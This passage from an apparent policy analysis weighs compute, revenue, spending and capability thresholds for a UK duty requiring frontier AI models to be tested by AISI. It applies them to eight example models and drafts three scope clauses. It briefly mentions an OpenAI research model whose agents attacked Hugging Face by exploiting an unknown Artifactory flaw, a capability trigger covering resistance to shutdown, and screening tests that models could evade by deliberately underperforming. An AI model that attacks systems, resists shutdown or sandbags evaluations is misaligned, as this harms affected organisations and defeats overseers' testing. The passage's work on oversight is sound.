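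Two older bills are also useful to a drafter. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes one with a single compute threshold, which only Congress could change. Developers above the threshold would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy or open-source a model without complying. This amounts to a testing duty, with no second criterion to cover models that the compute threshold misses.

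The other is a US Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024). It would have covered models available to people in the United States that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either general-purpose or designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear work or cyber capabilities. Because the compute condition applied to specialised models too, the bill would have missed biology models, which are trained with far less compute. President Biden's executive order of 2023 avoided this mistake by giving models trained mainly on biological sequences their own threshold of 10^23 operations. If a UK duty includes an alternative condition for specialised models, that condition needs its own compute threshold.

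The duty could also apply to companies whose total computing exceeds a threshold. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), by two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that AI companies log every job their chips run. Each company would sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers and capabilities research, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. The proposal is meant to check whether companies are slowing down, but a scope clause could use the same totals. A company with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. If 64% of those go to capabilities research, as in one of the paper's examples, that research uses about 8 × 10^26 operations a year. A threshold of 5 × 10^26 a year for capabilities research would cover this company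 even if it had split the work among many small models or released none of them.

Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, but argue that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough for a scope clause unless a company was very close to the threshold. The measure would still miss a developer with few chips.

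### Eight cases

**Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra** are the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023. If OpenAI's largest training runs had grown fourfold a year since then, Astra would have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That may be too high, because CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 FLOP as of May 2026, none of them from Anthropic. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would need only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP before post-training. A cautious range for both models is therefore 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

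**OpenAI's research model** ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. It could have been a small experiment or the start of a new flagship, so any range would be a guess.

**Kimi K3.1 Pro** was the best open-weight model in early December. Moonshot used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train Kimi K2, released 16 months earlier. If Moonshot's training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, K3.1 Pro would have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If it only doubled each year, the figure would be about 8 × 10^24. Reaching 10^26 would have required 33 times as much compute as K2.

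**Amazon's Ergo** scores slightly below K3.1 Pro on the general index that Raschka uses. Amazon may have trained it about as cheaply as K3.1 Pro, but could have afforded a far larger run. A range of 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP covers both possibilities, and the upper end would cost about $700m at $2 per H100-hour.

**Composer 2**, Cursor's coding model, is a commercial product built on open weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Training it took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor's own training accounted for about 1.8 × 10^25.

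**Evo 2** is the small specialised biology model. The Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, published its weights in February 2025. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, or about $3m of computing.

The example of **a well-funded laboratory with no sales** has to be partly hypothetical. Suppose it has raised $3bn, as Safe Superintelligence had by spring 2025, and spends $300m on one training run. That would buy between 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 operations, depending on how far computing prices have fallen.

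In the table, "probably" means that most of the plausible range is on one side of the threshold, and "unclear" means that the answer could easily go either way. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year. The capability trigger is the sample one for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and resisting shutdown, in the version that covers a model if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it has a listed capability. Designation here means only the test of £750m in yearly spending on general-purpose AI, since the other two grounds for designation repeat the compute and capability columns.

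| Model | Estimated FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | $100m training cost | $500m revenue | Capability trigger | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's research model | No useful range | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Yes |
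| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8 × 10^24 to 10^26 | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Amazon's Ergo | 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Composer 2 | 1.8 to 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Laboratory with no sales | 2 to 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
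| **Models sent to AISI in a year** | – | About 32 | 1 to 17 | 1 to 19 | 1,000 or more | 19 to 39, after 1,000 screenings | About 120 |

### Where the options disagree

The 10^26 column has a definite answer for only three of the eight cases, one of them hypothetical. This hardly matters for the two flagship models, since neither company would claim to be below the threshold, but for Ergo an outsider can't tell whether the duty applies to Amazon. Amazon could answer from its training records in a day, so a compute threshold is workable only if AISI can demand those records. Where the capability column is marked "unclear", even the developer may not know the answer until it runs the screening test.

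Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest example of a model that a high compute threshold would miss. Its training compute was probably below 10^26, but it is at least as strong in general ability as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, which can already build complete cyberattacks. A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot could have trained a similar model with less compute than that. The revenue and spending tests depend on Moonshot's accounts, which a Chinese company has little reason to share with UK authorities.

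The revenue test looks arbitrary when applied to Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor reported annualised revenue (one month's sales multiplied by 12) of about $500m in June 2025 and $1bn in November. Its actual sales for 2025 were probably near $500m, so whether the test covered Composer 2 could depend on when Cursor booked a few large contracts, which doesn't affect what the model can do.

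OpenAI's research model found and used an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool that companies run on servers. The sample capability trigger describes this behaviour, but it requires the flaw to be in software on at least a million devices, and Artifactory may not be that common. OpenAI would still have had reasonable grounds to suspect that the model could do the same to more widely used software. OpenAI easily meets the company tests, but AISI would also have to know that the model existed.

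None of the options in the table covers Evo 2, a DNA model. The sample trigger concerns help for someone with a science degree but no specialist training, and Evo 2 is mainly useful to specialists. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, so Evo 2 may well be safe. But someone with the weights could train it on those viruses, and a future model's training data might include them from the start. The list of capabilities therefore needs another entry, such as enabling a specialist team to design a pathogen more dangerous than any known one.

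Only the revenue test definitely excludes the laboratory with no sales, although that laboratory has trained one of the larger models in the table.

### How many models AISI would receive

The figures for 10^25 and the upper figure for 10^26 come from Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for 2026, which depend heavily on how fast computing grows. Kumar and Manning gave three-quarters of the weight to an estimate of 3.4-fold growth a year and one-quarter to the historical rate of 6.3-fold, a weighting they call subjective. They also left out models that one company makes by modifying another's, so products like Composer 2 would add to the total.

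The lower figure for the 10^26 threshold comes from outside estimates, which found two models above it in April 2025 and three in May 2026. The true number is probably much nearer 17, but Parliament would set AISI's budget without knowing it. For the $100m cost threshold, interpolating between the forecasts gives 12 to 19 models, and outside estimates would again support a far lower number.

A revenue test alone would cover every model a large company trains. If 500 such companies each trained or fine-tuned two models a year, AISI would receive 1,000 models a year, nearly all irrelevant. The capability figures come from the earlier screening example, in which 1,000 models exceed a floor of 10^24 operations. The designation figures are based on ten companies, each with a dozen models and large updates, though AISI could choose among them.

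A clause that covers too many models can also let developers release dangerous ones untested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an American framework that would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would cover only as many models as CAISI could test in time, and a British 28-day limit would work the same way. If AISI received 120 models and had time to test 15, developers could legally release the other 105 untested.

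### Three combined clauses

A narrow clause, close to Labour's "handful", would join two tests with "and":

> The testing duty applies to a general-purpose model if
> (a) its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, and
> (b) the developer and its connected companies spent more than £750m on developing AI in the last calendar year, or plan to in this one.

This clause would probably cover Fable 5.2 and Astra, and would cover Ergo and OpenAI's research model if training them took more than 10^26 operations. AISI would receive at most about 17 models a year, close to its present pace, and developers could work out before training whether the duty would apply to them. But the clause would probably miss Kimi K3.1 Pro and would certainly miss Composer 2 and Evo 2. The laboratory with no sales could avoid the duty by spending £700m a year. Deleting paragraph (b) would prevent this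 and add few models, since hardly anyone else can afford such a training run.

A second version would use "or" and give AISI some discretion:

> The testing duty applies to a model if
> (a) its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, or
> (b) AISI has reasonable grounds to suspect that the model has a listed capability, and has told the developer so in writing.

AISI could now add Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot is well known and its earlier models are evidence of what the next one can do. If AISI issued ten notices a year, it would have between 11 and 27 models to test. The weakness of this option is that a model can take AISI by surprise. AISI could not have sent DeepSeek a useful notice about R1 if it had not known that the model was coming, and by the time it had grounds for suspicion, anyone could have downloaded the weights.

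The third version would add a low floor and a screening test:

> (1) A developer must register a model with AISI and submit it for screening if the developer used more than (a) 10^24 operations to train it, or (b) 10^23 operations, if the training data was mainly biological sequences or chemical structures. (2) The testing duty applies to a registered model if (a) its training used more than 10^26 operations, (b) it reaches the pass mark on any screening test, or (c) AISI has reasonable grounds to suspect that it has a listed capability, and has told the developer so in writing. (3) A developer that uses more than 10^23 operations to modify an existing model must also count the operations used to train that model.

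All the panel's models with a known size would have to register, and the rest almost certainly would too. Evo 2 would take the biology screening test and face no further testing unless its score was worrying. Composer 2 would have to register even if Cursor counted only its own training. AISI would have to test roughly 20 to 55 models in full each year, probably in the lower half of that range because most models above 10^26 FLOP would also reach a pass mark.

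This version makes the fewest errors on the panel, but it is also the most expensive, and hundreds of developers of harmless models would have to register. The screening test in the earlier example still misses one dangerous model in ten, and it could miss more if models deliberately underperform. A small company could distil a capable model with 3 × 10^21 operations, as DeepSeek did with its Qwen student, and never have to register the result. Moonshot could also ignore the clause. AISI would then have to screen K3.1 Pro itself after publication, when it could only warn people and ask hosts and cloud providers to withhold the model.
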